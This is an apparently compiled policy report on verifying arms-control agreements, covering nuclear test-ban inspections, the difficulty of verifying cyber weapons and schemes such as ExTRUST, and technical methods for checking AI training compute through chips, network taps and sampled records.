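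Iraq had a more personal reason to resist inspectors in the 1990s, because inspections could put Saddam Hussein himself in danger. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too confident, because safer inspections might not have been enough if Iraq's leaders also believed, as Pauly found, that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

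The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can help. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere inspections", then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. American officials narrowed the access and devised a sensor for a Soviet missile plant to detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been using secrecy to hide incompetence more than military strength.

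### Three inspections or seven?

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some suspicious sites each year. According to a chronology in Time, in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to a study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Americans regarded promises to disarm without adequate controls as empty gestures, while the Soviet government saw inspection without disarmament as little different from espionage.

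By December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was again willing to accept two or three inspections. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already lowered the number it wanted from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. He offered to accept reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, and promised not to let the inspections be used to gather other information. Khrushchev had no way to check this assurance. He answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered them only for the sake of an agreement.

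In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described a "complete impasse" in his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* and proposed that the United States could accept three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union if it got two more for the Kuril Islands alone. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurils and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere.

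It was a clever security solution, but on 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer allow inspections. Harriman saw no use in arguing, according to his telegram in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

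Daley describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither number was a scientific result. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, whose doctoral thesis was *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). As he reports her argument, technical evidence narrows the range of plausible answers, because instruments have known detection limits and false-alarm rates. Political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and some of them exploit the uncertainty. For example, a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. How much this would help a state cheat depended on uncertain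 assumptions about geology, construction and other clues the test might leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining chance of it as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state that got caught.

Later definitions left similar room for argument. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes this definition, with a later addition, as the closest to an official American standard. But someone still has to decide which violations are significant and how long a response would take.

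Coe and Vaynman think hawks block agreements because the other side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them, and that it refuses because such monitoring is dangerous. They therefore don't see domestic politics as the deeper cause of failure. The test-ban talks partly support this view, since Moscow complained about spies and the treaty that succeeded needed no inspections. But the risk of espionage doesn't explain why American officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed.

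Comparisons across treaties also suggest that politics has a large influence on how intensively they are verified. Uppsala University (2026) scored treaties by the intensity of their verification, and those in its high-risk group averaged about 14 points more than those in its low-risk group. Exceptions included the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored only 18.8, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights and scored 36.5. Uppsala University found that politics explained these cases better than risk did.

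### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley thinks the fear of spying and the politics of proof would worsen each other in AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

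Suppose China worries that American analysts will infer too much from the data it provides, so it provides less. The United States becomes less certain that China is complying. Sceptics in Washington use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access. China then becomes even more worried about spying. Daley calls this a feedback loop.

The AI tools that help monitors spot an undeclared training run can also help a rival work out a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images, electricity use and news of hiring. A state also has to consider what a rival with better tools might later infer from stored data. In the invented example, improved analysis might raise the chance of detection at civilian data centres from 45% to 65%, which would be enough for an agreement. If it also raised the value of exploiting the data from 40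 to 55, the agreement would still fail, because the data would be too useful to the rival.

Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, both technically and in the way the inspecting institution works. It should also let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Kennedy's assurance to Khrushchev would fail this requirement because it relied on American good behaviour. The sensor at the missile plant came closer to meeting it because it limited what inspectors could learn.

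Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic that engineers could build something similar for data centres after a few years of serious work. Daley considers it a matter of conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile government. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but these are still far from a full inspection regime. He also points out that filtering the official data cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

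A second remedy addresses the politics. Daley wants the parties to agree on assumptions in advance and test possible methods of cheating under them, with independent replication, so that opponents can't raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on monitoring nuclear tests before governments agreed to a comprehensive ban in the 1990s, but that work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

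The feedback loop is a prediction based mostly on nuclear history, and that history includes a counterexample. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States reduced its inspection demands partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The United States and China might moderate their demands for the same reason if each had to let the other inspect its data centres. A leading state that inspected a middle power's data centres but kept its own closed would have much less reason to moderate its demands.

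### What secure equipment cannot settle

Daley concludes that verification overlaps with security engineering but can't be reduced to it. A cryptographic proof can limit what a monitor learns, but a government still has to decide how much risk to accept, who should judge ambiguous evidence, and how to hold an agreement together once one side sees a chance to gain an advantage.

Equipment can't verify future intentions either, which is why the study by Harack and colleagues excludes agreements solely about intentions. Even perfect training records couldn't show how a state would use the model the following year.

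Equipment also can't make governments want an agreement. Wiesner wasn't sure that the Soviet Union wanted a test ban, and if it didn't, no formula for inspections would have produced one. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that China and Russia have such different aims from the United States that meaningful arms control is impossible. The Cold War treaties are evidence against this, since the superpowers signed them despite opposing each other almost everywhere. AI's military value may be a more serious obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, which helps explain why states have banned chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

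Engineers also can't decide who should have voting rights. They can build a lock that opens only when three governments approve, but they can't say which governments those should be. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union proposed that a "troika" of one Soviet, one Western and one neutral official run the control system, so that each could block a decision. The American and Soviet foreign ministers discussed the proposal in June 1961, according to the State Department's *List of Documents*. Better seismometers would not have resolved the question of who should be able to block decisions. Similarly, a middle power in an AI agreement might have excellent protection for its data and still lose every vote.

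The parties also have to decide how to respond to a breach. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that even if a ban on nuclear weapons could be perfectly verified, states would still have to deter and defeat a state that chose to break it. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the penalties, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access. They would need to act quickly, because if monitors discover a banned training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, nobody may be able to confirm that every copy is gone.

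Some of the response could be automatic, as with the renewable chip permissions that Belfield discusses. Withholding these permissions might halt a banned training run, but it could also shut down civilian services, so the inspected state would have good reason to demand a say in when they may be withheld.

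## Can cyber weapons be counted or inspected?

Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant can count the equipment, seal critical machines, install cameras and measure radiation, then compare what they find with an agreement's limits. Inspectors of a state's cyber weapons would be looking for files that the state can copy or delete in seconds. Many would be tools that companies also use lawfully to test their own defences.

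*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes four principles behind established verification. Agreements can limit where weapons are, how many a state has, what measurable properties they have, or who can buy them. For software, limits on location, number and trade mostly fail. Limits on measurable properties still work to some extent, but the properties that can be measured are those of computers and networks, which reveal little about the weapons.

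### Location, number, trade and thresholds

A treaty can keep tanks or missiles out of a region because satellites and aircraft can photograph them. Software always sits on some physical machine, but its owner can send it abroad over a network or split it between several data centres. Reinhold (2023), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, adds that copies can sit in countries that never joined the treaty. Even an inspector who finds the right machine may miss the software, because an encrypted "hidden volume" looks like empty space on a disk and can be opened only with the right password and software. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.

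Missiles can be counted because each one is a separate object that takes time and money to build. An exploit can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can show that every copy has been deleted. A treaty could count distinct exploits instead of copies, but the total would be a poor measure of capability, since one exploit for a widely used operating system may be worth more than 50 for obsolete printers. The total would also depend on the counting rules, because an exploit that works on three versions of a program could count as one or three.

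Governments can license and trace exports of centrifuges, but an exploit can cross a border as an encrypted message, and both seller and buyer can disguise who they are. Restricting computers is no easier, because civilian and military users buy the same ones. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that lawful and unlawful activity differ only in how someone uses these products, which outsiders can hardly check.

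They consider measured thresholds the most promising of the four principles. Compliance would depend on how much of something a state uses, regardless of whether it owns any. For example, an agreement might cap the electrical power that a military computing facility draws. Such a cap would go out of date, since 10 kilowatts will support much more computing in a few years than it does now. Measuring power also wouldn't show what a facility is used for, because one that processes payrolls and one that attacks foreign networks can draw the same amount.

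### The same tools for testers and attackers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester's software scans machines for flaws, exploits them, and may install a remote-control program to show how far a real intruder could get. A criminal or an intelligence officer may use identical software without the network owner's permission, and inspectors can't tell from the file whether its user had permission. Reinhold and Reuter therefore think that finding such tools during an inspection would not prove a breach of an arms control agreement.

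They allow a possible exception for software built by hand solely for attacks, such as Stuxnet. But they report that the great majority of recent cyberattacks, including those attributed to states, relied on off-the-shelf tools, so a ban on custom-built weapons would miss most of them.

States have managed to limit some military technologies, even though almost all of them have civilian counterparts. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states could limit some and not others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap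 it is.

When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. When a technology is everywhere, the same access exposes more unrelated secrets, which worsens the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman identified. Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 military technologies on both variables and compared the scores with the history of arms control. Some of their examples fit into four groups:

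| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits and at first relied on satellites to check them | Warships: naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 set limits that each state checked with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

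Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Dual use alone doesn't prevent inspection. Nuclear enrichment plants are inspected even though the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. These plants are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so an inspector who sees everything inside one learns little about the country's tanks or ships. Software, by contrast, runs in nearly all of a modern state's institutions, so an inspector searching military computers for exploits would probably also see a great deal of unrelated information.

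This pattern comes from a small number of cases, with only five technologies in the dead zone. Two researchers designed the scoring, and they deliberately set aside political causes that may have mattered more in particular negotiations. A technology can also change groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites moved the other way, because a civilian spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Cyber weapons may be moving the same way as satellites, since the AI models that broke into AISI's simulated networks are also products for writing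 ordinary software.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls are the best-known attempt to regulate attack tools by what they do. They apply mostly to products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. A member government can therefore require a licence before a company sells a surveillance system abroad.

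Reinhold and Reuter report that many security researchers feared strict enforcement would hinder legitimate work. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American product and sends the manufacturer a working exploit to prove it. On a strict reading of the 2013 text, the researcher may be exporting controlled technology and need a licence first. The flaw would remain unfixed while officials considered the application. A company responding to an attack in several countries would have a similar problem, because its staff need to exchange samples of the attacker's code quickly.

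In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed strict rules for applying the controls, but dropped them after security companies and researchers protested. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The exemptions answered much of the researchers' objection, but they also made the controls depend on why someone sends a piece of code, which officials can't determine by examining the code.

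Wassenaar also does little to restrain governments that make their own weapons. A military agency that writes an exploit and uses it from its own offices does not need an export licence, and Wassenaar has no inspectors.

### What monitors could measure from outside

Reinhold and Reuter consider it an advantage that people built cyberspace and can change its rules. They also note that network operators already collect much of the data a verification system would need. They propose measurements that monitors could take without altering the computers they observe.

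Some of these measurements show how large a facility is:

- its electricity supply and consumption
- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces
- its network capacity and the amount of data it sends and receives
- the number and capacity of its connections to other networks
- the number of staff who maintain it

Physical signs such as power supply and network capacity are hard to disguise, and are most useful for spotting changes. If a military site doubled both within a year, neighbouring states would have reason to ask why. In 2013, the security company Mandiant cited new network infrastructure to support its claim that a Chinese army unit was behind attacks on American companies, but it also had evidence from the attacks themselves. Observers can't tell a cyber command from a new archive by growth alone, and one expert quoted later in this section says an attacker may need only a laptop.

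Other measurements show what a facility does with its network. The least intrusive collects only metadata, which records the sender's and recipient's network addresses, the time and the amount of data in each message, but not its contents. Investigators could use metadata to check whether a monitored military network sent data to a foreign power company an hour before a blackout. To protect secrets, the system could record only which network a message came from, not which machine.

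Monitors could also look for anonymisation services such as Tor, which sends traffic through a chain of computers to hide its origin. They can often detect that somebody is using Tor, though they may not be able to see where the traffic ends up. Finally, they could inspect the content of traffic for exploits of known flaws, using public databases of vulnerabilities. This would miss exploits encoded to avoid detection, and it can't directly detect zero-days, because the databases don't list them yet.

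Stored records partly solve the problem of zero-days, because once a flaw becomes public, monitors can search old traffic for attacks that used it. They might have to wait years, though, and by then the evidence might embarrass a government but would do little to stop it. A RAND study that Reinhold and Reuter cite found that zero-day exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

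The records have to be trustworthy, so Reinhold and Reuter suggest linking each new entry to the previous ones with a cryptographic signature. Changing an old entry would then invalidate everything after it. This protects records once the system has made them, but it doesn't help if the inspected state routes an attack through an unmonitored cable or launches it from rented computers in another country. Reinhold and Reuter leave open how to prevent such evasion and how informative each measurement would be in practice.

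### Searching computers for weapons

Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, are more optimistic about inspecting computers. In *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (2011), they wanted cyber agreements to include forensic searches, which examine computers for traces of past activity. They argue that a cyber weapon differs noticeably from other software, especially during its development, and that newer methods of summarising a disk's contents can find suspicious material quickly.

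Rowe and colleagues base their argument on how much work a serious attack requires. A state has to find flaws, choose targets, get access, control the attack and hide it. All of this needs infrastructure, which leaves traces. Cyber weapons are also unreliable because they depend on mistakes in other people's software, so their makers need to test them, preferably against real targets. Rowe and colleagues think monitors could watch the places where political, social or cultural disputes make an attack most likely, and separate state attacks from the ordinary criminal traffic around them.

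Some of the clues proposed in the 2011 paper have probably become weaker. The paper describes encryption and anonymity as easy to see and a good sign of something suspicious, but most ordinary web traffic is now encrypted. It also says that disguising how a program works has little legitimate use, although software companies do this to protect their products from copying.

False alarms would be a larger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors search 10,000 government computers, of which 20 hold banned attack tools. Their method detects 90% of the computers with banned tools but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, perhaps because security staff use them for testing. The inspectors would find 18 real violations among about 218 flagged computers, so roughly 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. They would then have to examine about 200 computers without banned tools more closely,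 and the inspected state would have grounds to complain about spying each time.

The inspected state would also have some control over what the inspectors saw. Rowe and colleagues propose examining computers seized during or after a war, which their owner has had less chance to prepare. In peacetime, a state could hand over clean machines and keep the others elsewhere. A forensic search can therefore find a weapon on a particular computer, but it can't show that a country has none.

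Rowe and colleagues also propose rules for how states use these weapons. Agreements could require attackers to make their operations attributable, so that the victim knows who is responsible, and reversible, so that the attacker can undo the damage. These rules would make it easier to investigate an attack by a state that followed them, but a state that intended to break the agreement would have no reason to make its attacks attributable.

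### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

A state that keeps an exploit secret leaves its own hospitals and ministries exposed to the flaw it relies on. If a rival has found the flaw too, the exploit is less useful, because the rival may have protected itself and could use the flaw against the first state. Both states might therefore be better off if somebody repaired the flaw, but neither can ask about it without revealing its own exploit.

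Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, designed a system for finding these shared flaws. It relies on multi-party computation, in which several computers exchange scrambled data and jointly work out an answer. The participants learn no more than if each had given its list to a trusted referee who announced only the result. ExTRUST works as follows:

1. Each state describes every flaw in a standard form that gives the type of mistake, the affected product and the name of the vulnerable function (the part of the program that contains the flaw). It then turns each description into a hash, a fixed-length string that works like a fingerprint.
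2. The states run a first calculation to find out how many entries the largest stockpile has. States with fewer add random dummy entries until every list is the same length.
3. Each state attaches two secret random keys to every entry. The main calculation compares the lists and publishes one key if another state has the same entry, or the other key if nobody does. Everyone sees the published keys, but only the state that chose a key knows which exploit it belongs to.

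Suppose state A has 40 exploits, state B has 30, and six are common to both. B adds ten dummy entries, and the system compares two lists of 40.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits entered | 40 | 30 |
| Dummy entries | 0 | 10 |
| Shared exploits it learns about | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits the other state hasn't seen | 34 | 24 |

Each state now knows which six of its exploits the other one has, and they can report the six flaws to the software's makers for repair. Once users install the repairs, the number of different exploits the two states have between them will fall from 64 to 58. With three or more states, each participant would learn from ExTRUST that another state also has a particular exploit, but not which state.

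The length of the largest list can reveal how many exploits a state has. B has only 30 exploits, so when it learns that the largest list has 40 entries, it learns the size of A's. The states could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a generous length, such as 100, and filling the rest of each list with dummies. The calculation would take slightly longer. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that two states with up to 100 entries each would need about two minutes, five states with 500 entries about half an hour, and 15 states with 1,000 entries just over eight hours. They based these estimates on a random calculation of the right size, without comparing any real exploits.

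Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype of a simpler system, in which states hash their descriptions of flaws and publish the hashes in a shared record that every state keeps a copy of. They found that a state could make up plausible descriptions, hash them, and secretly check for matches in its own copy. Multi-party computation prevents this because no state has the others' hashes. The researchers also rejected secure areas built into commercial processors, because every participant would have to trust the country that made the chips.

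ExTRUST is the most fully worked out of these proposals, but it leaves several things unproved, most importantly whether a state has entered its whole stockpile. Suppose A keeps back its ten best exploits, two of which B also has. The system would report four matches instead of six, and B couldn't tell that anything was missing. ExTRUST therefore can't verify that a state has kept to a limit on the number of exploits or given them up.

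If A trusts ExTRUST, it gains little from cheating by hiding exploits that it believes are unique, because the system never reveals an exploit that only one state has. A would mainly want to hide exploits that it is using now, or that it wants to keep even if B has them too.

A state could also enter flaws it doesn't have. B could replace some of its ten dummies with guesses about a program it suspects A can break into. If a guess matched, B would learn that the flaw was real and which function to examine. The calculation protects the data states enter, but it can't show that those states have working exploits. Reinhold and colleagues also warn that several states could secretly agree to manipulate which matches appear, although they consider this unlikely in an arms control setting.

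The matching depends on two teams describing the same flaw in the same way. If one team classifies a mistake more broadly than the other, the system will miss the match. If two different flaws of the same type occur in the same function, the system may report a match that doesn't exist, and a state might then give away an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches to false ones because false ones would quickly discourage governments. They leave to future research whether experts working separately would produce matching descriptions.

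Even a correct match doesn't guarantee that the flaw will be repaired. A could protect its own computers without telling the software's maker, or use the six exploits before B had the flaws repaired. An agreement could require both states to report every match to the maker within a few days. Each would know whether the other had complied, because it would know which flaws were supposed to be repaired.

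How much good this would do depends on how often states find the same flaws. The RAND study found that outsiders publicly discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year, which would be about two of A's 40. This suggests that the assumption of six shared exploits may be too high, although the study's figure doesn't measure how much two secret stockpiles overlap. Two states that searched for flaws with similar AI models might find more of the same ones, but both could also use AI to replace the six repaired exploits quickly.

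### Sceptics and a nuclear precedent

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), then fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argue in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that traditional arms control can't be applied to cyberspace. Their reasons are that states can't measure each other's strength, can't predict what new techniques will do, can't monitor compliance and would struggle to punish a violation.

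Even if cyber weapons could be counted, the count might not measure a state's strength. Many cyber weapons work only against particular systems, so two stockpiles of the same size could have very different military value. The skill of a state's hackers might be a better measure, but a treaty can hardly limit skill, especially when many skilled hackers don't work for governments.

They argue that a state would have to open all its government networks to inspectors, because people can write hostile software almost anywhere. Those inspectors would learn about weaknesses that their own government could exploit. Each state could instead spy on the other's networks, as states once used satellites to watch missile bases. But a satellite only takes pictures, while someone who breaks into a network to check compliance might also be preparing an attack. A state that discovered the intruder couldn't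 tell the difference and might retaliate, which could cause the conflict that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The fourth objection concerns enforcement. A state that detects a violation has to identify who was responsible and convince the other parties, some of which may lack the skills to check the evidence. This may take months. Governments would also disagree about what response is proportionate, particularly if the attack damaged only data. Borghard and Lonergan still see a use for confidence-building measures.

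Maurer is more hopeful in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), though he doesn't claim that anyone can verify limits on cyber weapons today. He argues that nuclear weapons looked just as hard to control in 1945, and that governments spent decades building the means to control them. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control uranium from the mine onwards, because nothing less seemed able to prevent cheating, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

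Monitoring technology improved gradually. In 1949 American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1958 experts meeting in Geneva proposed using seismic sensors to narrow the area inspectors would have to search. Later treaties added exchanges of geological data, and the 1996 test-ban treaty created an organisation to run a worldwide network of sensors. Early attempts to transmit television pictures from spy satellites produced only blurry images, so the CIA had to drop canisters of film by parachute instead.

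This history weakens any claim that cyber verification is impossible because nobody can do it now, but it doesn't show that a solution exists, and Maurer's article proposes no method for cyberspace. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground whatever its owner does, and better instruments could detect smaller shocks from further away. An unused exploit has no comparable physical effect for a better sensor to detect.

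The Geneva idea of using sensors to direct inspectors fits some of the newer proposals. Changes in a facility's power supply or unusual traffic from a military network could prompt questions, and inspectors could then examine a few machines. This would be less intrusive than opening every government network, which Borghard and Lonergan think verification would require. It would work better for attacks in progress than for stored weapons, because an attack has to send data over a network.

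The two sides also mean different things by arms control. Borghard and Lonergan discuss agreements that limit weapons and allow states to check compliance. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* quotes a broader definition from the researcher Andrew Futter, which includes any measure that reduces the incentive to start hostilities, limits the damage they cause or makes relations more stable. ExTRUST could qualify under Futter's definition even though it can't verify the size of a stockpile.

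### Banning actions instead of tools

If inspectors can't find or count cyber weapons, a treaty could prohibit certain uses of them. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) reached this conclusion in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland. The experts were arms control and cybersecurity researchers and people involved in policy, interviewed individually online in December 2021 and January 2022.

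The experts raised five main obstacles:

- **Definition:** more than half said that nobody has a suitable definition of a cyber weapon, and some denied that such weapons exist.
- **Dual use:** the same code and knowledge serve attack, defence and espionage.
- **Verification:** inspections would have to be extremely intrusive, and copies could survive elsewhere.
- **Technical change and private ownership:** the tools change quickly, and companies own most of the infrastructure that monitors would need to use.
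- **Political will:** states are still discovering what these tools can do for them and expect rivals to cheat.

The experts cited definitions and politics most often as obstacles. They put more weight on political will than the earlier research had, much of which dated from 2001 to 2016. One compared cyber weapons with chemical weapons, which require large factories, and said a cyber programme "could literally be one laptop". The study was small and included nobody from Russia or China, and no second researcher checked how the transcripts had been sorted. It can show which obstacles these experts considered important, but not how widely others share their views.

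The experts saw little chance of verifying limits on the weapons themselves. Reinhold and colleagues therefore recommend that states define and punish prohibited actions, which one expert called "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". The idea comes partly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose so that chemists don't have to give up every dangerous substance. The interviewers may have encouraged this answer by asking whether a similar focus on purpose would be useful for cyber weapons (their questions are printed in an appendix).

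A ban on actions avoids several of the problems with banning tools. Governments could prohibit attacks on hospitals or power grids without defining a cyber weapon, and penetration testers could keep their software. The rule would cover attacks by human hackers, old viruses or AI models, so new technology wouldn't make it outdated. One expert suggested that all the states capable of such attacks could agree on which targets are acceptable.

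It would also make attribution essential, since a prohibition on attacking hospitals has little force if nobody can establish who attacked one. Another expert said that a rule based on purpose can't work unless investigators can find the people responsible. According to the study, many people ten years earlier had thought attribution much harder, perhaps impossible, but governments and companies now do it regularly. They don't always convince others, because the best evidence often comes from intelligence they won't publish.

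Espionage is harder to fit into such a rule. An intruder in a power grid's control system may be gathering information or preparing to shut the grid down, and the access looks the same in both cases. A treaty that prohibits only the shutdown lets states prepare attacks on each other's grids, but one that also prohibits the intrusion bans a form of spying that many governments practise and would be reluctant to give up.

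A treaty would also bind only governments, although Reinhold and colleagues hope it would make them less willing to shelter criminal or political hackers. It would let every state keep its exploits, just as the Geneva Protocol let states keep their chemical weapons, so governments would still have to prepare for a rival that ignored the treaty.

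## What can technical methods verify about AI chips, training and models?

An exploit fits on a memory stick, but training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of electricity. Inspectors therefore have something physical to count and measure. How much this helps depends on which of three claims they want to check:

- A data centre did the computing that its owner declared, and nothing else.
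- The state has no other large computing sites.
- A particular model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks, or won't.

An agreement on cyber-capable AI depends most on the claim about the model, which is also the hardest to check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but they expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The working paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which fits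 training a leading model much better than using one to break into a network.

### How many chips a training run needs

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take a single chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds. Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 chips.

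The same arithmetic gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need for smaller runs:

| Cluster | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 chips | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 29,000 chips | 14 minutes | 1 day | 100 days |

A lower cap on training compute therefore requires inspectors to watch for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations and would leave clusters of 16 chips unmonitored. A state could complete a banned run in three days with 10,000 chips, but would need five years with 16.

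A state could also link several smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, so they think inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Checking the declared work

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no physical traces. An inspector can't tell what chips computed last month by looking at them, so the data centre has to keep records, and the inspecting state needs a way to check those records without reading commercial or military secrets.

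Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a system that could work with existing chips:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the data centre's cables.
2. The taps turn the data into hashes and send only the signed hashes to the inspecting state. The data centre's owner keeps the data itself.
3. The inspecting state later picks some records at random. The owner loads the original data for those records into a secure facility with no outside connection, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered anything.
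4. The facility repeats the work, compares the result with the owner's declaration, and releases an answer in a format that both states have agreed.

Neither state would have to trust the other's chips, because separate machines would repeat the important calculations and compare results. Guards and cameras would still have to watch the equipment. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The draft is a design for others to criticise, but some parts of it have been developed further. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method for hashing and timestamping all the data that enters or leaves a cluster.

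Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests doing the later checks in a neutral data centre that both states oversee. The facility would protect the inspecting state's secrets too. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

Checkers can repeat a sample of the training because it proceeds in steps, and a developer can save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. They start from one snapshot, train on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. Chips don't always round numbers in the same way, so small differences between runs complicate the comparison. Checkers also have to make sure that nobody designed the data or code to pass the test while hiding other work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

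Random sampling reduces the number of records that inspectors need to check. If 1% of the records in a log come from prohibited work, a single random check has a 99% chance of missing that work, and 300 checks have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of all missing it. About 300 checks therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one prohibited record, whether the log contains a million records or a billion.

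That result depends on a complete log and reliable checks. If each check recognises illicit work only half the time, the inspectors need about 600 checks. No number of checks will find prohibited work that was never logged. If a state kept the illicit share of the records to 0.01%, the inspectors would need about 30,000 reliable checks. Whether such a small share matters depends on how much computing the log covers. Even 1% of the work of 3 million chips is enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations within 100 days.

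Cankaya notes that a check may also fail because of a hardware fault or a flaw in the checking software. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, 300 checks on a compliant state have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The two states would need to agree in advance how to investigate failed checks, or a cheating state could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction.

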